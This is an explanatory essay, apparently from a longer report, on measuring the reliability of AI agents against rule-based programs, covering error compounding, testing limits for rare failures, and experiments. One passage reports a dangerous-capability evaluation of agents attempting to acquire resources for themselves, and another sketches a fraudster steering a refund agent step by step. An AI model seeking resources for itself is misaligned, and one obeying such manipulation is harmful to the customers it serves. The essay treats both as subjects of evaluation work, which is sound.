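An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time is more likely than not to fail a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, the same is true at 693 steps, so making errors ten times rarer makes the feasible task about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in step accuracy, which look unimpressive on short tests, can let an agent complete much longer tasks. But to complete a fifty-step task 99% of the time, an agent can make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

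The formula underestimates success when agents notice and repair their errors. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs four fifths of those errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance of success over fifty steps rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. But an agent can repair an error only if something reveals it while it can still be undone. An agent that searched for the wrong booking can search again, but it may not be able to get back money it has sent. Recovery therefore removes mostly minor errors, leaving fewer failures but making a larger share of them severe, as in the refund example.

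The formula can also be too pessimistic when errors cluster. Suppose half of all runs are easy, with no errors, and the other half are hard, with 98% reliability per step. The average is still 99% per step, but the share of runs that finish fifty steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 68%. Alenezi calls pⁿ an upper limit because errors are often correlated and can cascade, but in this example correlation raises the share above pⁿ. The formula is too optimistic when steps become less reliable as a run goes on, for instance because the agent builds on an earlier mistake.

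Experiments have found that models complete chains of subtasks both more and less often than multiplying the success rates of the separate subtasks would predict. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of twenty subtasks that involved calling online services. Excluding chains that no model could pass, the models completed 74%, compared with a prediction of about 41%. Recovery from errors can explain only part of this gap, because not all twenty steps were compulsory. The test checked only the final result and the earlier results that later work depended on, and half of the successful runs needed no more than 14 calls.

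*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a faster decline than the formula predicts, and attributes it to agents persisting in their mistakes. One model completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. However, the average over all ten models fell more slowly, from 76.3% to 50.5%, whereas applying the formula to that average would predict about 34%.

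*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured accuracy step by step and found that it fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. Wang and colleagues examined failed runs and found that in 72% of them, something in the record already pointed to the mistake while the run was still going. The agents did nothing about these signs in 88% of such runs. Their sample contained only failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents caught their mistakes and went on to succeed.

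*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent errors as a useful baseline but concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, for reasons researchers cannot yet reliably predict. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent steps all succeed is pⁿ. An airline can use this formula to see why a long task needs very reliable steps, but it has to measure success on whole tasks. It can also shorten the tasks or divide them up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes breaking work into the smallest possible steps, so that the model handles one at a time and makes fewer errors on each.

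### Mass harm from a written rule

The refund example favours the program by assuming that all its errors cost $20. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, shows how much harm a simple written rule can do. The scheme was meant to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year.

Under Australian law, benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns nothing for six months while claiming benefits, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year. Averaging his income over the year assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The student appears to have hidden income during the months without work, and may receive a demand for money he does not owe.

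The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the responsible department's own analysis in 2014 had shown that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry, put the false debts charged to about 433,000 people at A$1.73 billion. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men affected by the scheme who had died by suicide, and was confident that there had been other such tragedies. The government had budgeted for savings of almost A$4.8 billion, but the scheme ended up costing it about A$565 million.

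A program that applied this rule exactly would have passed verification but failed validation. The rule was simple, yet it was not corrected quickly. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but officials left explicit mention of averaging out of the proposal to ministers and later misled the Ombudsman. The government continued to raise debts based solely on averaging until November 2019. Individual appeals made little difference because the appeals tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts, as Terry Carney told the University of Sydney (2023).

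An airline comparing the program with the agent should therefore include the chance of a large fault in the program. Suppose a mistaken rule would wrongly deny $500 refunds to 70,000 passengers, and repaying them would cost $35 million. If the chance of this fault is one in fifty each year, it raises the program's expected annual loss by $700,000, from $400,000 to $1.1 million, which is the same as the agent's.

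Robodebt is weaker evidence that agents would do better. The Commission considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm, and using an agent could remove them too. Damage from a written rule is also easier to repair once somebody admits the error. The government could identify the debts that averaging had produced and reduce them all to zero, whereas an agency whose agent had misjudged some cases would have to re-examine its cases one by one. The Commission recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. An agency using an agent could publish its prompt and policy documents, but these would not determine every decision.

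### Expected loss or a limit on severe failures

Refusing to replace a program can also harm people. For example, a hospital's program for sorting referral letters might overlook 200 urgent cases a year, while an agent would overlook 50 and introduce no new kind of harm. Each year the hospital waits, 150 more patients are treated late than if it had used the agent. These patients are easy to leave out of the decision because nobody knows which letters the agent would have sorted correctly. Supporters of driverless cars make a similar argument. The argument is strong when the new system's failures are of the same kind as the old one's, and weaker when the new system can fail in worse ways.

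Expected loss is the right test when losses are numerous, independent, small compared with what the organisation can afford, and can be compensated with money. The refund desk meets these conditions. Suppose an improved agent still makes 5,000 errors a year but only ten severe ones. It would lose about $300,000, which is $100,000 less than the program. If the airline allowed no more than five severe failures per million requests, it would have to reject this agent and lose the extra $100,000 every year by keeping the program. The rule would bring little benefit, because a large airline can absorb a loss of $20,000.

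A separate limit makes sense when one failure could destroy the organisation or do harm that no payment can repair. A guaranteed loss of $1 million a year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected value, but the second could bankrupt the airline. The estimate for the rare disaster is also less reliable. If the true chance is one in 300, the expected loss is more than three times as large, and years of normal operation might not reveal the mistake. A regulator has a further reason to set a limit when many organisations share a model, because each organisation counts only its own losses.

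Fairness can also justify a limit. Expected loss adds up everyone's gains and losses, so the airline's savings can cancel out harm to a passenger who gets no share of those savings. If the refund agent occasionally sent a passenger's home address to a violent former partner, lower staff costs would not make up for the harm to that passenger.

Rabanser and colleagues treat any worsening of their safety measures as a breach of a hard constraint, and note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target is extremely strict, but it is above zero. A limit of zero would rule out programs and human clerks as well as agents. An organisation can instead set a maximum rate for each kind of severe failure, discard every option that exceeds any of these rates, and choose the remaining option with the lowest expected loss. The limits have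 to apply to the existing system too. Robodebt would have exceeded any reasonable limit on false debts, even though its calculations followed a written rule.

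## How much testing can show about rare failures

In the earlier refund example, the agent had to keep severe failures to about 15 per million requests to cost the airline no more than the program did. To check this before switching, the airline can run the agent on many test requests and count the severe failures. A good agent will usually have none, so the airline needs to know how low a failure rate that result can establish.

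### What a clean record proves

If an agent has the same probability p of a severe failure on every run, and the runs are independent, its chance of no severe failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% chance of severe failure per run has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without one, so 100 such runs are weak evidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1%. 300 runs without a severe failure are stronger evidence, because the same agent would have only a 5% chance of completing them.

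The usual bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have just a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n clean runs, the airline can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, meaning that an agent with a higher rate would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

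A perfect score on a 500-task benchmark therefore shows only that the failure rate is below 0.6%. At a million requests a year, that allows up to 6,000 failures. A benchmark of this size is almost useless for detecting severe failures. The agent in the refund example had 50 severe failures per million requests, more than three times the break-even rate, yet it would complete 500 tasks without a severe failure about 97.5% of the time.

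To confirm a rate below 15 per million, the airline needs 3/0.000015, or 200,000, runs without a severe failure. A single severe failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the airline then needs about 316,000 runs in total, with no second failure. An agent that is only somewhat better than the limit will probably not pass the original test. An agent with a true rate of 5 per million has a 37% chance of completing 200,000 runs without a severe failure, and one with a rate of 1 per million has an 82% chance.

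The airline can also get by with fewer test runs if it caps payments. If the cap limits the cost of each severe failure to $1,000, the break-even rate rises to about 306 per million, and 10,000 runs without a severe failure are enough to confirm that the actual rate is below that.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Industries that depend on safety-critical equipment set numerical limits on failure. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels, each ten times stricter than the one before. For functions that act only when something calls on them, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit is a probability of failure per demand. For functions that run all the time, it is a rate per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, work out how much failure-free operation each limit requires. Some of their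 figures are:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean record for 95% confidence | Clean record for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |

Three hundred million hours is about 34,000 years. The aviation target of one failure per billion flight hours is stricter still.

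In 1993, two NASA engineers examined whether testing could ever confirm such a target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same model as the rule of three and add time. Software that handles K inputs an hour handles Kt inputs in a mission of t hours. If it fails on each input with probability p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of at least one is

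1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵗᵖ

The target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, the mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the probability of failure on each input has to be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. A system that just met this target would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. If engineers tested 10,000 units at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

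Testing takes much less time when a system receives inputs infrequently in use but engineers can test each one quickly. Suppose each test input takes a tenth of a second. For the same target, a system that receives one input a minute needs about 1,900 years of testing. One input an hour reduces this to 32 years, one a day to 16 months, and one a month to 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that real systems seldom benefit this much, because slower systems tend to do more work on each input. Testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

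A refund agent benefits from the same effect. Its target is far looser than an aircraft's, and testers can run many copies at once against a simulated booking system. If a test conversation takes two minutes and 100 copies run in parallel, 200,000 runs take less than three days. Checking the results takes much longer, because a person who spent three minutes on each run record would need 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

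Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how long a system that has worked so far will go on working. As Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains, a system that has run for some number of hours without failure has only an even chance of running for the same number again. The argument is *Bayesian*, meaning that it starts from a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after n clean runs the chance that the next m are also clean is

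(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is just over one half, so an agent that has completed 500 tasks without error has roughly even odds of completing the next 500 without error. Someone with good reason, apart from the test, to expect a low failure rate would give better odds.

Fixing faults as they appear does not remove the limit. Engineers sometimes plot how a program's failure rate falls with each repair and extend the line. Butler and Finelli did this for a program that failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and 0.08% after six. The line reached their target failure rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. Testing finds the common faults early, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of use.

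### Programs face the same limits

These limits apply to any system that engineers judge only by its outputs, including the airline's refund program. If the 24-hour rule passed all of three thousand tests, that alone would show only that it fails less than once in a thousand requests. Engineers trust the program more than that because they can read its code and sometimes prove facts about it, which they cannot do with the model inside an agent.

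Aviation has relied on such other grounds for decades. According to Littlewood, the 1992 guidance for airborne software, DO-178B, recommends development practices and sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no known estimation method could be trusted at the necessary level. Littlewood objects that good practice is necessary but nobody has shown it to be sufficient. He grants that the service records of recent airliners bore out their engineers' earlier claims, although an Ariane 5 rocket was lost despite equally competent engineers.

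The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The evidence for the safety case included records of how the software was written, extensive tests and one of the largest automated code analyses anyone had attempted. But some of the code was too complex for the analysis, and the tests did not represent real demands. The experts agreed that even this much evidence supported only one failure in 1,000 demands, which turned out to be acceptable when they reassessed the safety of the whole plant. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the number needed for 99% confidence that the software met the original requirement.

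Sizewell B also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup system. Littlewood shows how such a backup can justify a claim that no feasible test could. Suppose the software fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup has no design faults at all. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that both systems fail is at most

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The same reasoning can apply to an agent whose payments must pass through a gate. Testers measure how often the agent attempts a forbidden refund, and reviewers read the gate's code to judge how likely it is to contain a mistake. The product of these two probabilities applies only to the rule that the gate enforces, so it gives no assurance that the agent won't send a permitted refund to the wrong passenger.

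### Conditions that agents strain

The rule of three is easy to misuse. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and calculate a safety level. They argue that this generally fails because the assumptions behind the mathematics do not hold. Agents make several of those assumptions harder to satisfy.

**The test requests must match real use.** Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs be identical to that in real use, because one rare difference can invalidate the estimate. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. The supplier's records contain no such combination, so a customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures that no amount of the supplier's data could have predicted.

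Suppose one in 10,000 real messages from passengers to a refund desk contains a long pasted email thread, and the agent always mistakes an old request in the thread for the current one. This causes 100 failures per million requests. If the testers wrote only short, tidy messages, they could run the agent 200,000 or 200 million times and never see this failure.

Repeating the same tasks does not solve this problem. An airline could run a 500-task benchmark 400 times and obtain 200,000 runs, but it would still have tested only 500 messages. If those messages were drawn at random from real traffic, there would be a 95% chance that none contained a pasted thread, and all 200,000 runs could then finish without a failure. The repetitions measure how consistently the agent handles those 500 messages, but provide almost no information about how it handles others.

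**The runs must be independent.** If a hidden cause affects many runs at once, the bound can be wrong even when the test messages are realistic. Suppose the vendor's servers have a faulty configuration on one day in a hundred. On those days the agent fails severely on one request in a hundred, and on all other days it never does. Its average rate is 1/100 × 1/100, or 100 severe failures per million requests. If the airline does all 200,000 of its test runs on a single day, there is a 99% chance that it picks a day without the fault, sees no failures and wrongly concludes that the rate is below 15 per million. The method is supposed to have at most a 5% chance of giving a wrong bound.

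The airline was wrong to count runs, because the cause of failure varied by day and it had tested on only one day. To be 95% confident of catching a condition that holds on one day in a hundred, it would have to test on about 300 different days, though a few hundred runs on each would be enough. In use, the desk would face this condition on three or four days a year, with about 27 severe failures on each.

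Shared causes of failure can be hard to find even when engineers look for them. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to rule out any dependence on GPS signals in a piece of software and assured assessors that there was none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Every earlier run had a working GPS signal, so more runs with a working signal would not have exposed the problem. An agent's runs also share a model, a prompt and the vendor's servers. If the agent keeps notes from one conversation to the next, it can also carry an error from one run into many others.

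**The system must stay the same.** Littlewood's cautious approach is to treat a program as new after any repair and count only the failure-free runs since then, because a bad repair can make the program worse by an unknown amount. An airline that edits its agent's prompt every month would have to repeat its 200,000 runs every month, because each edit may affect any decision. If the vendor updates the model silently, the airline may not know that its earlier test results no longer apply. Butler and Finelli add that a failure rate that varies over time requires more testing, because engineers have to estimate it separately for each period.

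**Someone must judge each outcome correctly.** The bound holds only if testers notice every severe failure. If a judge misses half of all severe failures at random, a clean record of n runs shows only that the rate is below 6/n. A judge that always misses one kind of failure is a bigger problem, because more runs will never reveal it. This could easily happen if the airline uses a second language model as the judge, since models tend to make the same mistakes. False alarms also add work, because people have to check them all. A judge that wrongly flags one run in 1,000 would raise about 200 false alarms in 200,000 runs.

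Agreement between repeated runs cannot replace a judge. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of recovering on twelve programming tasks that an agent had failed partway through. The options were retrying, checking the work, and handing over to another agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, two separate sets of runs agreed on the best option 85.4% of the time, but the chosen option succeeded only 1.4% of the time in new runs. In every case of agreement, all the options had failed and so tied for best.

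### When a failed attempt leaves something behind

The rule of three gives a failure rate per run, but harm sometimes depends on what someone can achieve over many runs. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators run these tests to find out whether they can rule out that an agent could complete a harmful task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Because complete successes are rare, they divide the task into ordered milestones and start the agent several times from a prepared state at each one.

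In an evaluation published in 2024, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate, at 97.5% confidence, that a model with that record could make 169 attempts, each at a single milestone, before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. That figure assumes every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the limit is only ten attempts.

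Both numbers follow from the calculation behind the rule of three. Forty runs without a success give an upper bound of 8.81% on the chance of passing a milestone, because (1 − 0.0881)⁴⁰ is 1/40, or 2.5%. This treats the milestones as equally hard, which is at or close to the worst case. If failures erase all progress, the agent has to pass four milestones in a row, and its chance of doing so from a given starting point is 0.0881⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. A series of 169 attempts has 166 possible starting points, so these chances add up to just under 1%. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts.

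If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes in the series are enough. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

The figures 169 and 10 apply only to that record and that target, but saved progress also matters in ordinary deployments. Suppose a fraudster who wants a refund for somebody else's ticket has to persuade the refund agent to change the email address on the booking and then to pay the refund to a new card. Each step works one time in a hundred. If the airline undoes every change when a conversation fails, both steps have to work in the same conversation, and he has about a 1% chance of succeeding in 100 conversations. If the changed address stays in the database, he can return the next day for the second step, and his chance over 100 conversations rises to about 26%, even if he attempts only one step in each. Tests of the two steps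 would give the same results in both cases, so the airline also has to check which changes remain after a failed conversation.

The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. The tests do not check it, and a hidden common cause would violate it. For example, if some condition holds in one series of attempts out of a hundred, and every attempt succeeds when it holds and fails otherwise, the chance of passing two milestones is 1 in 100, but multiplying the separate chances gives 1 in 10,000. The paper also cites earlier work showing that estimates from milestones can be lower than the success rate on the complete task.

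### Estimating failures too rare to observe

In ordinary testing, failures turn up only by chance. Several other methods can estimate lower failure rates with fewer runs, but each needs extra information or an extra assumption.

One approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose the airline wants to know how often its agent overpays by more than $10,000. It runs 20,000 requests and keeps the tenth with the largest overpayments. It then generates 20,000 new runs that resemble those and again keeps the worst tenth. If the overpayments pass $10,000 after five stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares staged estimation, which takes about 100,000 samples for an event this rare, with ordinary sampling, which takes about ten million for an error of around 10%.

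The method needs a score that shows how close a run came to failing, so it will not work if the agent goes straight from correct refunds to enormous ones. *SCARCE* learns its score from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. In a test on misread handwritten digits, where heavy sampling could supply the true failure rates, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of the conventional method with a hand-designed score.

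*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies staged estimation to the numbers inside a language model. It estimates how often random input text makes the model rank one particular token first, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper's method was often more accurate than the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates carried a heavier penalty, as they might in a safety assessment. Methods that searched for input text that would produce the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero, which a reader could mistake for proof of safety.

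These results come from very small models with one, two or four layers. The method assumes that a fitted statistical distribution describes the model's internal numbers, and some of the extreme values it explores may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as a diagnostic aid and "not a formal safety-certification method".

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare event by making the event more common and then correcting for that change. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's weights until it often produces the unwanted output. They then weight each such output by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is its probability under the original model and q(y) is its probability under the altered one. If the altered model produces a forbidden output in a tenth of its runs, and each of those outputs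 is a million times less probable under the original model, the estimate is 0.1 × 1/1,000,000, or one in ten million.

The test events were mostly appearances of a chosen token in the model's output. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computing time spent altering the model. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small, old model, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The larger of the two models tested had 2.6 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents.

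Importance sampling can also underestimate the failure rate. If an agent can make a forbidden payment in two ways and the altered model produces only one, the estimate will usually be too low, and the omission may not be visible in the samples. The method requires access to the weights, so an airline that rents its model cannot use it without the vendor's help. It also estimates the failure rate for one fixed input at a time, while the airline needs an average over everything passengers might write.

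Testers can extrapolate from the riskiest inputs they have found. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each test query, the probability that repeated sampling would produce a harmful response. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much higher. *Extreme-value theory* describes how the highest value in a sample grows as the sample gets larger, and engineers use it to estimate rare floods from ordinary years of river levels. Jones and colleagues use it to estimate, from a feasible number of test queries, how high the probability of a harmful response could get among the billions of queries that a deployed model may receive.

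Testers can use this method without observing a failure, but the test queries must resemble future ones and the pattern at the top of the sample must continue beyond it. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing queries from past traffic or a small trial release, and note that forecasters could check the fit and add uncertainty estimates. An unfamiliar kind of request that makes the agent fail every time would not follow the pattern.

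An airline can also use a Bayesian prior to include earlier evidence. Suppose its previous agent completed 100,000 runs without a severe failure, and its engineers judge the new one similar enough to count those runs in full. Another 100,000 clean runs then lower the bound on the failure rate to 15 per million. Without the earlier runs, the airline would need 200,000 new ones to reach that bound. But this reduction depends entirely on the engineers' judgement that the agents are alike. If the new agent fails in a way that the old one did not, the earlier runs are no evidence about that failure, and the airline has established only that the rate is below 30 per million.

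## What controlled experiments have measured

An airline may need hundreds of thousands of runs to confirm that severe failures are rare, but ordinary mistakes are common enough to count in far fewer runs. In a controlled experiment, researchers give two systems the same tasks under the same conditions, or repeat one task while changing a single condition. This shows whether an agent makes mistakes more often than a program, and how much its results depend on chance or on the wording of a request.

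### Scripts and agents on the same office work

*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared an agent with scripts built in UiPath, a tool for robotic process automation (RPA), on three practice exercises for office automation. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and operated a desktop computer from screenshots.

One exercise was to copy employee records from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields change position after every round. Another was to watch an invented share price and report when it fell below $70. The last was to collect the details of four invoices from a web table and from images, and write them to a file. The investigators ran each system ten times per exercise, but ran the agent only once on the web form because its software kept freezing, and reloading the page erased all its progress.

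| | Script: successful runs | Agent: successful runs | Script: average time | Agent: average time | Time to build the script | Time to write the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 140 s | – | 40 min | – |
| Share price | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 54 s | 110 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 203 s | 240 min | 15 min |

Průcha and colleagues compared the success counts using *Fisher's exact test*, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both systems were equally reliable. Four of the twenty invoice runs failed, all of them the agent's. If the failures had been distributed at random, one system would have had all four about 8.7% of the time. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if this probability, the *p-value*, is below 5%. For the share price, the p-value is 1 because there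 was only one failure, which had to come from one system or the other.

One more failure or a larger sample could have changed the verdict. If the agent had failed on the invoices once more, the p-value would have been 3.3%. With twenty runs per system and the same proportions, it would have been 0.3%. Combining the share-price and invoice runs gives five failures in twenty for the agent and none in twenty for the scripts, with a p-value of 4.7%. The evidence leans towards the scripts, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The agent's six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between 26% and 88%, and the script's ten successes in ten are compatible with a true failure rate of one in four. Průcha and colleagues' conclusion that the scripts were more reliable is stronger than their test supports. The difference in speed is much clearer, with p-values of about 1% and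 0.001%.

The agent's failures had different causes. On the invoices, it sometimes opened a spreadsheet program it did not need, and those runs usually failed. On the web form, it found the right fields even after they had moved, until the software froze. The freeze came from the deployment, not from the model's reading of the page, and newer software might well avoid it.

The development times come from one developer who built each automation once. The 240 minutes for the invoice script include an hour spent learning about text recognition and another hour correcting a formatting mistake. Even without those two hours, the script took eight times as long to write as the prompt. Apart from the moving form fields, the experiment ran the scripts only on the pages they were built for, so it did not test redesigned pages, where agents should have the advantage.

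The healthcare comparison in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* used a newer agent, and the result was closer. The script and the agent both had to log in, search for patients, download their laboratory reports and classify the exams. They did equally well on every step except classification, where the script was right in 98.90% of cases and the agent in 96.49%, so the agent made about three times as many errors. The agent missed about one in 28 of the exams it was supposed to pick out, while the script missed none. The agent also wrongly picked out more exams, and its results changed between two rounds with the same patients.

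That script finds exams by searching the reports for fixed pieces of text. It will keep working reliably as long as the laboratory writes its reports the same way.

### Agents and rules engines

Some work consists almost entirely of applying written rules to facts, and a program that does this is called a *rules engine*. In most experiments on such work, the engine or its rules supply the answers counted as correct, so the engine gets a perfect score by definition. An engine built on Robodebt's faulty income averaging would also have scored 100%. The results therefore show how often a model departs from the encoded rules, but not whether those rules were encoded correctly.

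*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 51 fairly simple US tax returns, with complete data for each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of them right. Some errors were very small. For an income of $26,000, one model applied the percentages for each tax bracket and got $2,789, but the official instructions require a printed table, which gives $2,792. If errors of up to $5 per line had counted as correct, the best model would have got 52% of the returns right. Success rates fell when a model had to get the same return right in several runs. Bock and colleagues work for Column Tax, which sells a tax engine, and the models they tested date from the first half of 2025.

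*TaxLab*, a later test from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, covers newer models and a harder task. The agent receives only part of a taxpayer's information. It has to notice what is missing, ask a simulated taxpayer for it, and fill in the forms within thirty minutes. It can consult official guidance. The correct answers come from 3,142 executable rules, and an accountant checked each rule against the official source it cites.

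Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the strictest measure, getting every key field right in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 filled in 91.9% of the key fields correctly and reached the right final result in 81.8% of cases. A tax return has many fields, so a small error rate per field leaves at least one error in a large share of returns, just as a small error rate per step does in long tasks. The stronger models' errors were concentrated in a few topics. Opus 5.5 made errors on the deduction for medical and dental costs at 5.2 times its average rate. An organisation could use such a finding to have a person handle returns that claim this deduction.

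TaxLab does not show that a program would do the agent's whole job better, because the rules calculate a return from a full set of facts that somebody still has to collect. The 64% and the earlier 32% come from different tasks and measures, so the difference between them is not an estimate of progress.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, looked for the point at which models stop following rules correctly. They tested eight models on rules with exceptions to exceptions. One set of rules, modelled on construction insurance, works like this:

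1. The insurer does not pay to repair a defective part.
2. It does pay for damage that the defect causes to other property.
3. It does not pay for damage that builders do to other property just to reach the defect.
4. On projects worth at least £100 million, it does pay for that damage.
5. It still refuses if the defect was in the design.
6. On projects worth at least £500 million, it pays even then.

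In March 2026, GPT-5.4 approved a claim under the last rule for an £800 million project but refused the same claim for a project worth exactly £500 million. Programmers also get such comparisons wrong, but once someone corrects the comparison in a program, it stays correct for every claim.

The stronger models all correctly answered all 43 questions about a simpler rule, the English-language requirement for British citizenship. On an invented law about certifying spacecraft crews, which has three levels of exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 61 of 68 cases. Simpson and colleagues reran the seven failed cases ten times each, and all seventy answers were wrong. The airline could not have caught errors like these by running its agent several times and taking the majority answer, because they recurred in every run.

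Different models can also make the same mistake. Simpson and colleagues wrote twenty insurance cases to be especially hard, and three of the four configurations they tested, using models from two companies, wrongly approved the same claim. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the larger finding that models from different vendors often choose the same wrong answer.

Simpson and colleagues tried to fix the spacecraft errors with a prompt that told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately and warned it about chains of exceptions. Its score fell from 61 to 44 out of 68. It refused four eligible people instead of seven, but it also approved twenty ineligible people, which it had never done before. The researchers tested only one such prompt systematically, so another might have worked.

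A month later, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right with the same model name, prompt and test software. Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the improvement, because at least six cases that had failed in every earlier run now passed. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, so the cause may have been the serving software or an unnoticed difference between the two tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell slightly, from 62 to 60. By April, an insurer relying on a March measurement would have had a figure that was too low for Opus and too high for Sonnet.

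Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in the result, since their company makes the rules engine they tested. They also scored the engine against its own rules, and one of them, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases. Their strongest evidence against these concerns is a trial on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public test of legal reasoning. The engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models in that trial, although GPT-5.4 lost some points because of the prompt format. In the tests on their own four sets of rules, the applicants' data were already sorted into fields, so the experiment did not test tasks such as reading a passenger's letter, which are the reason organisations want agents.

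They also corrected two of their own results. GPT-5.3 had seemed to get only 3 of 11 cases right because the test software was cutting off some replies before the answer appeared. The correct count was 7. They withdrew a claim about the effect of reasoning effort on GPT-5.4 because nobody could reproduce it. The software that runs an experiment is part of the deployment being tested, and its bugs can easily be mistaken for failures of the model.

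### Five runs of the same task

An airline needs to know how an agent's failures are distributed, as well as the success rate that a comparison with a program gives. Rabanser and colleagues measured this distribution for 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench after the curators removed the faulty ones, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. GAIA's tasks involve browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps of reasoning to find a short factual answer. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which leaves only variation from sources such as numerical rounding.

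Their measure of *outcome consistency* starts with the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, written p̂. The score for that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

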